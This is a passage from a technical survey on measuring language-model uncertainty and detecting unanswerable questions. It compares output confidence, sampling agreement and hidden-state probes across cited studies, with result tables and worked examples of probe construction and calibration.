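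| Detector | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| Moderate | 73% | 27% | 0.73 | 0.183 |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.133 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.072 |

The moderate detector achieves only about 15% of the possible improvement, and the good one about half. Answerable questions are four times as common here, so even the good detector flags 8 of them along with 18 unanswerable ones.

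Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to predict whether a question was ambiguous. One of their examples asks what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word; the answer could be "dyslexia" or "anagram". On a set of such questions, the best single predictor for Llama 3.1 8B was the model's internal activations, with an AUROC of 0.73. Six measures of uncertainty computed from the model's outputs had AUROCs of only 0.54 or 0.55.

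The researchers then used ambiguity to improve the prediction of errors. One method trains separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions and weights their results by how ambiguous the question seems. Another adds a penalty for ambiguity to the predicted chance of error. They tested both methods with true and with predicted ambiguity labels. For some individual uncertainty measures, adding information about ambiguity raised the *prediction–rejection ratio* by more than 10 points. This ratio is 0 when a score is no better than random at choosing which answers to reject, and 100 when it is perfect.

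The gain makes sense because the error rate rose steeply with measured uncertainty on unambiguous questions but was similar at low and high uncertainty on ambiguous ones.

### When low confidence does reveal an unanswerable question

A single score could be low for every unanswerable question. If confidence is defined as the probability of a correct answer, it should be 0 for all of them. The 100 questions are a bad case because they were chosen to have the same raw score. If a model gave low scores to another 80 unanswerable questions, a threshold would catch those 80 and miss only the 20 at 0.9. How many unanswerable questions a threshold misses depends on how many of them score as high as right answers do.

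How well output confidence identifies unanswerable questions varies with the type of question. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real countries and about countries that don't exist. Output confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90, but it was close to chance at detecting false presuppositions in questions from real users. Wagner attributes the separation to the model being less confident about names it recognises as fictional. But the real countries in this test were prominent, so the model may have been less confident about unfamiliar names in general, and it might do the same with an obscure real place.

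Orwell and *Tom Sawyer* are both familiar, so that kind of hesitation can't be relied on there. More training data about Orwell might even make a model answer the question more fluently.

Chauhan (2026) reports a broader failure in *DECK*, after testing 15 scores on 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, the best score based on token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The best score based on agreement among samples had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59, and the best based on a language model's judgment of the answer had one between 0.53 and 0.58. Chauhan concludes that the models produce confident, repeatable fabrications, which no score computed from the output can detect.

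The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. All 500 questions were unanswerable, so the AUROC could only measure how well the scores separated refusals from fabricated answers. Refusals can be as confident and repeatable as fabricated answers, which alone could bring the AUROC close to 0.5. The result suggests that these scores can't be used to distinguish correct refusals from fabricated answers, but it doesn't measure how well they separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

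A low score also doesn't indicate what the system should do next. It might need to search the web for an obscure fact or, as in the prednisone example, ask how much the dog weighs.

### Several right answers can look like ignorance

Some questions cause the opposite mistake. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with two questions about headache drugs, each of which a model answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples. The first asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol. All 18 right answers are "acetaminophen", so agreement among samples gives a confidence of 0.9. The second asks for any over-the-counter drug for a headache. Six of the answers are "acetaminophen" and twelve are "ibuprofen", so the confidence in "acetaminophen" is only 0.3, although both drugs are correct. (Ibuprofen would get 0.6,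 which is still too low.)

MACE, a benchmark built to study this, contains 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. The questions cover six areas, including awards, political offices and rivers, with 500 questions for each combination of area and number of answers. Most come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Ten experts checked the entries, because a missing right answer would make a correct reply count as an error. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds right answers with almost no change to the wording.

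The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 70B. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated percentage | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

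As the number of right answers to a question increases, accuracy rises but all of these confidence scores fall. Agreement among samples is close to the accuracy when there is one right answer, but 26 points too low when there are six. A map fitted to the single-answer questions would leave this score almost unchanged on average, while a map fitted to the six-answer questions would raise it a lot. A single map fitted to both would apply a correction somewhere between these two, just as the map in the earlier example gave a value between 0.90 and 0.

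Stated percentages and P(True) fall much less as the number of right answers grows, probably because the model doesn't have to divide them among those answers. But they were too high however many right answers a question had.

This problem can be worse for better models. When questions had six right answers instead of one, agreement among samples fell by about 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by about 6 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model can produce more of the right answers, so its samples vary more.

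Wang, Ni and colleagues propose measuring confidence by adding up the token probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of checking whether the answers agree. Two right answers with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 then give a confidence of 0.9. On a mixture of all four question types, the sum had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On single-answer questions alone, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.805 and 0.802.

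The gain is small, but summing the probabilities loses information about disagreement between answers, which is often a sign that the model is guessing. If a model gave two different wrong years for Orwell's *Tom Sawyer*, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, its confidence would also be 0.9.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared this problem with ambiguity, using 539 sets of three related questions. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one that is ambiguous. For instance, they turned a question about the first football club to win three named European competitions into one about the first club to win "all three of those tournaments". The right response to the ambiguous version is to ask which tournaments the person means.

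Three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters overwhelmingly picked one interpretation of the ambiguous questions and answered with apparent confidence. Scores from all the confidence methods tracked answer quality best when every question had a single right answer. No method was best throughout. The percentages the models stated as their confidence did well on the data with ambiguous questions, especially for the larger models, but helped little when several answers were right. An engineer who chooses a score by testing it on ordinary trivia may therefore choose the wrong one for a chatbot that also receives ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers.

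### Uncertainty from ignorance and from the world

Researchers often divide uncertainty into two parts. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, and more data or a better model could reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the world, as with a coin toss, and remains however much the model learns. This division explains the headache example well, since uncertainty about which of two suitable drugs to choose doesn't come from a gap in the model's knowledge.

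However, the model's distribution over answers can't reveal which part is which. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two parts by comparing the model's distribution p with a true distribution p*:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true answer distribution. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p* ‖ p), which measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p*.

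One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated the true answer distribution, p*, from how often each name appears with the relevant facts in a large body of text, which gave 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model with those same probabilities has an epistemic uncertainty of 0. If a model gives the same two probabilities on a question whose only right answer is Anna, its epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.33, or 1.11. Any score computed only from the model's probabilities is the same in both cases.

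In general, for any model distribution p over K answers, the true distribution could be p itself, which makes the divergence 0. It could also put all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under p. That lowest probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. When every question has one right answer, a widely spread p always means that the model lacks information about the answer, which is why these scores do well on ordinary trivia.

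The definition isn't ideal for deciding when to abstain. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but its divergence from p* is infinite because it gives Anna no probability. More importantly, the definition requires a true distribution over answers. Orwell didn't write *Tom Sawyer*, so no such distribution exists for the year he finished it, and a question with a false presupposition like this fits neither part.

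Missing context also fits poorly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. If a system can only reply once, no amount of training removes the uncertainty, so it looks aleatoric. A chatbot that can ask which country the person means can easily reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet more data of the usual kind never reduces it, while a single observation of another kind removes it completely. The dog's weight is an everyday example.

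Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the estimates were measuring nearly the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues still consider the division useful in training, particularly for choosing which new examples to label, since a label is worth getting only where it can reduce ignorance.

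Comparing different models' answers can also help catch confident mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses variation among one model's answers to measure aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between models to measure epistemic uncertainty. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, disagreement between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A second model can therefore expose an error that the first one repeats every time, as long as the second doesn't make the same mistake.

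## Measurements that separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions

If confidence mainly reflects whether an answer is likely to be right, a model should be about as confident when it answers an unanswerable question as when it gets an ordinary question wrong. Wagner tested this on five open chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Two signals from each question

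Each model answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware (120 of each for Qwen2.5 3B), with instructions to use only a few words. Wagner recorded each model's *output confidence* and *hidden state*. Output confidence consisted of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token's distribution. The hidden state was the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

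Wagner then trained logistic classifiers on each signal to predict whether a question was answerable and, for answerable questions, whether the answer was right. The table shows their AUROCs on new questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answer, from confidence | Right answer, from hidden state | Answerable, from confidence | Answerable, from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
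| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

Wagner calls the classifiers "equal-capacity" because they are of the same type, but their inputs differ greatly in size. For Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier gets two numbers and the other gets 4,096.

Confidence separated right answers from the rest but did little to distinguish wrong answers from unanswerable questions. In standard deviations from the mean, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. The answerability score from its hidden state averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same groups, so it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones whether or not Gemma answered correctly. The other four models had the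 same pattern. Like Gemma, Qwen2.5 3B was slightly more confident on unanswerable questions than on the ones it got wrong.

The low AUROCs for answerability partly reflect how few questions these models got right. For any score,

AUROC(answerable) = accuracy × AUROC(right vs unanswerable) + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC(wrong vs unanswerable)

Suppose a score ranks right answers above unanswerable questions 80% of the time, but ranks wrong answers above them only 50% of the time. Its AUROC for answerability is 0.61 if the model is right on 35% of answerable questions and 0.77 if it is right on 90%. Wagner finds no trend with model size, but across four of the five models the AUROC rises with accuracy. The exception is Qwen2.5 14B, whose confidence was also worst at detecting right answers. A frontier model could therefore score well above 0.67 on this test and still be as confident on unanswerable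 questions as on answerable questions it gets wrong.

### How much the wording gives away

SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so Wagner tested how well the wording alone predicts the label. A classifier that used only which words a question contained had an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the hidden state's near-perfect result could therefore come from recognising the type of question.

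Wagner also trained the answerability classifier without any wrongly answered questions. The classifier still grouped them with the correctly answered ones, separating them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, so the grouping doesn't depend on how Wagner labelled the training data. It could still reflect wording, because the wrongly and correctly answered questions come from the same sources.

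Asking some models directly can reveal whether a question is answerable, though ordinary token probabilities do so poorly. Wagner asked each model whether it could correctly answer the question and used the probability of "yes", a form of P(IK), as the score. The AUROC for answerability was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

The best evidence that hidden states contain more than wording comes from testing a probe on a data set very different from the one it was trained on. A probe trained on Gemma's SelfAware activations had an AUROC of 0.76 on questions about real and invented countries, and one trained on the country questions had an AUROC of 0.64 on SelfAware, both far below 0.98.

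A further test used questions about the capitals, official languages and currencies of real countries. The models' knowledge of some of these countries, such as Comoros, was unreliable. Internal signals identified the unfamiliar countries with AUROCs of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output confidence. These questions have answers, so the test concerns the limits of the models' knowledge rather than unanswerable questions. The test was small, with 28 to 59 groups of matched items per relation.

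### False presuppositions in real questions

CREPE is a harder test of answerability because its sound questions and its questions with false presuppositions come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner used 500 of each, and wording alone separated them with an AUROC of only 0.59.

| Signal | AUROC for false presuppositions, five models |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
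| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the question rests on a false premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means | 0.74–0.78 |

The last method scores a question by where its activations fall along the line between the average activations of the two classes. This requires less fitting than a full probe.

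Most of the near-perfect separation seen on SelfAware was gone, but the hidden state was still the most informative measurement. Its advantage over confidence may be somewhat inflated, because Wagner used the same prompt as before and stopped each answer after 24 tokens, although the questions call for a paragraph of explanation. Confidence in a full answer might be more informative, whereas the hidden state doesn't depend on the answer.

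An AUROC of 0.7 allows only very cautious answering. Wagner looked for a threshold on the probe's score that would keep the system from answering more than 15% of questions with false presuppositions, and certified such a threshold for four of the five models. On new questions, Llama answered 8% of the questions with false presuppositions and 25% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5 3B answered 9% of each, no better than choosing at random. A system that answered a random 5% of questions would usually pass certification, although Wagner writes that certification is impossible with a chance-level signal.

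### Telling a model to check premises

An operator could instruct the model to look for false assumptions. Wagner tried this on 120 CREPE questions with false presuppositions and 120 without, none of which had been used to train the probe. The table shows how often each model objected to a premise.

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B: false / sound | Qwen2.5 7B: false / sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
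| Always check premises | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| Check a random 35% of questions | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| Check the 35% that the probe rates least answerable | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

The instruction made both models object far more often, but Llama became only slightly better at choosing when to object, and Qwen did not improve. One of the false objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Using the probe to choose which questions got the instruction made the objections more selective.

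In this balanced test, the probe raised the share of Llama's objections that were justified from 56% to 75%, less than the rough tripling of precision that Wagner describes. False presuppositions are also rarer in practice. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found them in about 13 of 100 questions from real chatbot conversations. At that rate, the justified share would rise from 16% to 31%, and most objections would still be mistaken.

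A model can also be right to object to a question but explain the objection badly. In an automatic comparison, only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises matched CREPE's corrections, though the comparison may have missed some valid paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off on four benchmarks, including CREPE, with four small open models and the larger Gemini 3 Flash. Methods that rejected more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. The methods failed mainly at fact-checking. With web search, Gemini rejected 94% of the false presuppositions in a set of general questions but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and accepted only 31% of the true ones. If 13% of questions have false presuppositions, simply answering gives the best average score, although that score treats accepting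 a false presupposition and rejecting a true one as equally harmful.

Models differ greatly in how often they object to a false premise without being told to. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* reports that a language model running on users' own devices answered 69% of 110 questions that had false premises. The Gemma and Llama models in the same test answered about 26% and 13%.

### Two thresholds and two risk limits

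Wagner's proposed policy answers a question only if its answerability score and the answer's confidence score both reach their own thresholds. The operator sets separate limits on two error rates:

- the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers, here at most 15%;
- the share of the model's wrong answers that the system gives instead of withholding, here at most 50%.

Wagner fitted the scores and thresholds on one part of SelfAware, used Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify both error rates on another, and measured coverage on the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, all four policies below met both limits. The fused policy uses a logistic model to combine the two scores.

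| Policy | Right answers given, test | Unanswerable questions answered, certification | Wrong answers given, certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0 of 41 | 1 of 18 |
| Answerability threshold | 7 of 16 (44%) | 0 of 41 | 2 of 18 |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |
| One fused score | 13 of 16 (81%) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |

A threshold on confidence alone has to be so high to exclude unanswerable questions that it also excludes most right answers. Adding a second signal removes this problem.

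The size of the gain is very uncertain, because the 75% and 31% differ by only seven questions. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 48% to 93% and 11% to 59%. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy got a certificate in 68 of them, with an average coverage of 59%. For the three smaller models, it got a certificate in only 18 to 32 of the splits. Some of these failures may have occurred because Wagner chose the thresholds on the same questions used to train the probes, where the scores look better than on new questions.

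In the original split, the policy was certified for only one other model, Qwen2.5 14B, where it gave 8 of 17 right answers. In the results, the answerability threshold alone also passed for that model, with 6 of 17, although Wagner describes the policy as the only one certified for it.

The 50% limit is lax. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 100 such questions, the policy would give about 31 of the 42 right answers, and the limit would allow it to give 29 of the 58 wrong ones, so nearly half of the answers it gave could be wrong. The observed rate was much lower, at 3 of 18, but no policy with two thresholds met a limit of 30% or less for any model.

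The fused policy's certificate covered the two error rates separately, although Wagner argues that a fused score cannot do this. It could do so because the two kinds of error can be counted separately whatever score made the decision. Two thresholds do have the advantage of showing why the system abstained. The system can then point out a possible false premise when the answerability score is low, and search for more information when only the confidence is low.

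SelfAware's wording problem affects this test too, since a score that tracks the typical wording of the answerable questions would also help. Wagner couldn't repeat the test on CREPE because its long answers have no simple right-or-wrong labels.

### Sampling and larger models

Wagner's confidence scores all came from a single answer, so the results don't show whether agreement among samples would do better. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example where agreement appears to do better. Qwen 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question with "D", which was wrong, at a token entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If the model had put almost all its probability on D, as an entropy of zero implies, samples from the same distribution would nearly always be D, so the two measurements must have used different settings. The example is therefore weak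 evidence that sampling itself does better.

Goloburda and colleagues ran a better test of 16 confidence methods on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 59 on questions with a single right answer, but fell to 44 when they added ambiguous versions of those questions. The best of the 16 methods scored 45 on the combined set.

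In Gemma 3 12B, the scores showed less uncertainty about ambiguous questions than about questions the model answered wrongly. Its sampled answers agreed because they were based on one interpretation of the question. Sampling therefore doesn't remove the overlap Wagner found, at least for ambiguous questions. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 that didn't use token probabilities found the same kind of decline. None of these experiments included questions with false presuppositions.

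### Confidence and correctness inside the model

Two related studies examine whether a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that its confidence does not. Both used only answerable questions, so they cannot show whether detecting unanswerable questions requires a separate signal.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) combined semantic entropy with a probe that predicts whether the model's answer will be right. The paper tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong trivia answer in every sample, so its semantic entropy was zero, but the probe could still assign such answers different risks. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.844 with semantic entropy, 0.888 with the probe and 0.910 with both.

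The gain did not generalise well. Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. For Ministral 8B on medical questions, the AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. Phillips and colleagues fitted the combination of the two signals on the same questions as the probe, which probably made the probe look more reliable than it was and gave it too much weight on new questions.

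Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for the internal sources of uncertainty and error in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one input. They identified features linked to uncertainty by comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers on MMLU, and features linked to error by comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones.

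In Llama, 700 features were linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to error and 102 to both. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, while suppressing error features usually had almost no effect. This suggests that uncertainty and error are partly separate inside the model. But Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of features, and when they moved the boundary between "confident" and "uncertain" to the median, only 7.5% of the error features kept their classification.

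Patel and colleagues suppressed 55 of the features linked to both, which raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy of the answer from 0.82 to 0.21. They present this as an improvement, but an entropy that low implies an average confidence of at least 85%, so the model must have become badly overconfident.

The internal features also predicted right answers slightly less well than output entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.787 for three of the features linked to both, compared with 0.805 for entropy. Information about correctness may be spread too widely for a few features to capture. In GPT-2 small, a much older model, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that each feature explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness, while probes using all the activations explained more than 35%.

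## Reading answerability from a model's internal states

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal states. In Wagner's tests, probes detected unanswerable questions better than output confidence did. Researchers have been building answerability probes since at least 2023, but they still disagree about what the probes detect.

### How to build a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*, at every token. To build a probe, an engineer runs the model on a question and copies the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The activations at this position can draw on the whole question, and the model computes its first word from them. For the model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, this gives 29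 lists of 2,048 numbers per question. The engineer usually tries several layers and keeps the one that works best on held-out questions.

After collecting activations for several hundred questions labelled answerable or unanswerable, the engineer fits a linear rule. *Logistic regression* chooses a weight for each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label as well as possible. The *difference of means* is simpler. With h for a question's activations, it computes

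v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable) and score = h · v/|v|

Suppose there are only two activations, which average (2, 1) for answerable questions and (5, 5) for unanswerable ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The answerable average scores 2 and the unanswerable average scores 7. If the question about when Orwell finished *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* has activations (4, 4), it scores 5.6, which is closer to the unanswerable average.

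Logistic regression can use correlations between activations, so it often fits the training data better. But with thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples, it can also fit chance patterns in the data.

Both methods need the model's activations, so outsiders can only probe models with public weights. A company could probe its own closed model, but the main studies of answerability probes use open models, most with 3 to 31 billion parameters.

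### Models that answered anyway

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, studied the internal states of models that had invented answers. They gave three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MuSiQue (questions that require several facts). For each model and data set, they trained a logistic probe to predict answerability on 800 examples, using the last layer's activations at the first token of the answer.

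The table shows F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last row is calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own abstentions, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's own abstentions, prompt mentions unanswerable questions | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
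| Probe, ordinary prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model answered most of the unanswerable questions, yet a probe could identify them from its activations. The evidence is strongest for SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. In the Natural Questions test set, 69% of the questions are unanswerable, so the probe does only slightly better than labeling every question unanswerable. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with probes on the model's input layer, which scored between 15 and 48. This baseline is weak because labeling every question unanswerable scores higher.

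Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt worked about as well as the probe on SQuAD 2.0 and almost as well on Natural Questions. However, it lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models and data sets.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Slobodkin and colleagues altered Flan-UL2's activations so that no linear probe could predict answerability from them. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while exact matches on answerable questions fell only from 87.1% to 82.0%. The model had therefore been using some of this information, though it still answered many questions that it should have declined.

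### Choosing a direction by its effect on the model

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) applied the difference of means to Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They prompted the model to write "unanswerable" when the passage lacked the answer, and computed a difference, or *direction*, at every layer and at several positions near the end of the prompt. They then added each direction to the model's activations on other questions and kept the one that most increased the average logit of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

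On new questions from the same data set, a logistic probe flagged about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On other data sets, the logistic probe's recall fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. Choosing a new threshold for each data set brought the direction to within 2.6% of a direction derived from that data set. Lavi and colleagues didn't adjust the logistic probe's threshold this way, so a badly placed threshold may also explain some of its larger drop.

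The directions came from questions about passages, but they reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware with new thresholds. They reached only 59 to 62 on CREPE's false presuppositions. Incorrect labels also limit any probe's measured performance, and they accounted for 26 of 100 errors checked manually on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions.

Adding the chosen direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. These results clearly show that the direction influences whether the models abstain. They are weaker evidence that it represents answerability, because Lavi and colleagues had selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable", and adding it made the models reject answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

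### Platt scaling for an answerability score

A probe's score has no natural scale, like the support vector machine scores for which Platt designed his method. An engineer can fit the same logistic curve to the probe's scores, with "unanswerable" as the outcome instead of "the answer is right". In the example with two activations, a slope of 2 and an intercept of −9 would turn the Orwell question's score of 5.6 into σ(2 × 5.6 − 9) = σ(2.2), or a 90% chance that the question is unanswerable.

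The probe supplies information that recalibrating the answer score could not. Suppose the model's answer, 1939, has a recalibrated confidence of 0.62, from a map fitted only to answerable questions, and the probe gives the question a 10% chance of being answerable. If the probe's output doesn't help predict which answerable questions the model gets right, the chance that the answer is correct is 0.10 × 0.62, or about 6%. For the question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with the same confidence but a 95% chance of being answerable, it is 0.95 × 0.62, or about 59%.

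The labels are also simpler. Whether a question is answerable doesn't depend on the model's reply, so the engineer doesn't have to decide whether a correct refusal counts as a right answer.

The probability still depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Many studies use test sets that are half unanswerable. If only 20% of users' questions are unanswerable, and each kind of question looks the same as before, the odds that a question is unanswerable should be divided by four. The Orwell question's odds then fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. Lowering the intercept by ln 4, or about 1.39, makes this correction for every question.

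A probe can rank questions well by answerability and still classify them poorly if its threshold is wrong. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on two versions of each short scenario, one with the evidence needed to answer a question added and the other with an irrelevant sentence added. The probes almost always ranked the answerable version higher. But with thresholds from the training data, their average accuracy over the two classes was only 64% for Qwen2.5 7B and 59% for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing thresholds on other scenarios, without changing the probes, raised this to 90% and 92%.

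### Training with and without the passage

However, recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, and the ranking depends on the probe's training examples. Deleting the passage is an easy way to make an unanswerable example, but a probe trained on such examples may learn to detect a missing passage. In use, it has to recognise a passage that discusses the right subject without answering the question. For example, SQuAD 2.0 pairs a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc.

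Zhang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the same questions, labels and answerable examples, but included these non-answering passages for only one set. They then calibrated both sets with Platt scaling on the same labelled questions, all of which had passages. The table shows results on 1,312 SQuAD 2.0 questions from new articles.

| Model | Passages in unanswerable training examples | AUROC | Brier score |
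|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Kept | 0.947 | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Removed | 0.923 | 0.106 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Kept | 0.934 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Removed | 0.904 | 0.121 |

Calibration did not close the gap. For Qwen, in a decomposition of the Brier score similar to Murphy's, 0.015 of the difference came from how well the scores separated the two kinds of question and 0.002 came from miscalibration, the only part that an increasing map could remove.

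The advantage didn't hold for every probe. When Zhang and colleagues combined a difference-of-means probe for Gemma with the probability of the abstention reply, training without passages gave a slightly better Brier score. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the probes trained with passages learned to compare the passage with the question.

Zhang and colleagues next used the probes to decide which of a model's answers to keep on 11,873 other SQuAD 2.0 questions. They scored the system's replies from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the reference answers, giving credit for abstaining when a question had no answer. Qwen scored 82.7 with the probe trained on passages, 78.7 with the other probe and 81.5 with no filter. Gemma scored 78.9, 76.9 and 70.7, respectively.

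The better-ranking probe kept more right answers, but it also kept more answers to unanswerable questions. This can happen because Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the overall score, and the extra right answers outweighed the extra mistakes. An operator who considers those mistakes more serious should limit them directly. The probe trained with passages still had the higher overall score when the researchers set thresholds to keep at most 5% or 10% of answers to unanswerable calibration questions.

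### New subjects and longer conversations

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tested how well probes trained on one kind of unanswerable question work on other kinds. It used six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six data sets, two for each kind: maths problems with missing information, questions about passages that lack the answer, and questions whose answers nobody knows.

Probes transferred well between data sets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between the maths sets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the passage sets. The AUROC for transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and the direction of transfer. Probes trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on that data set but only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths sets.

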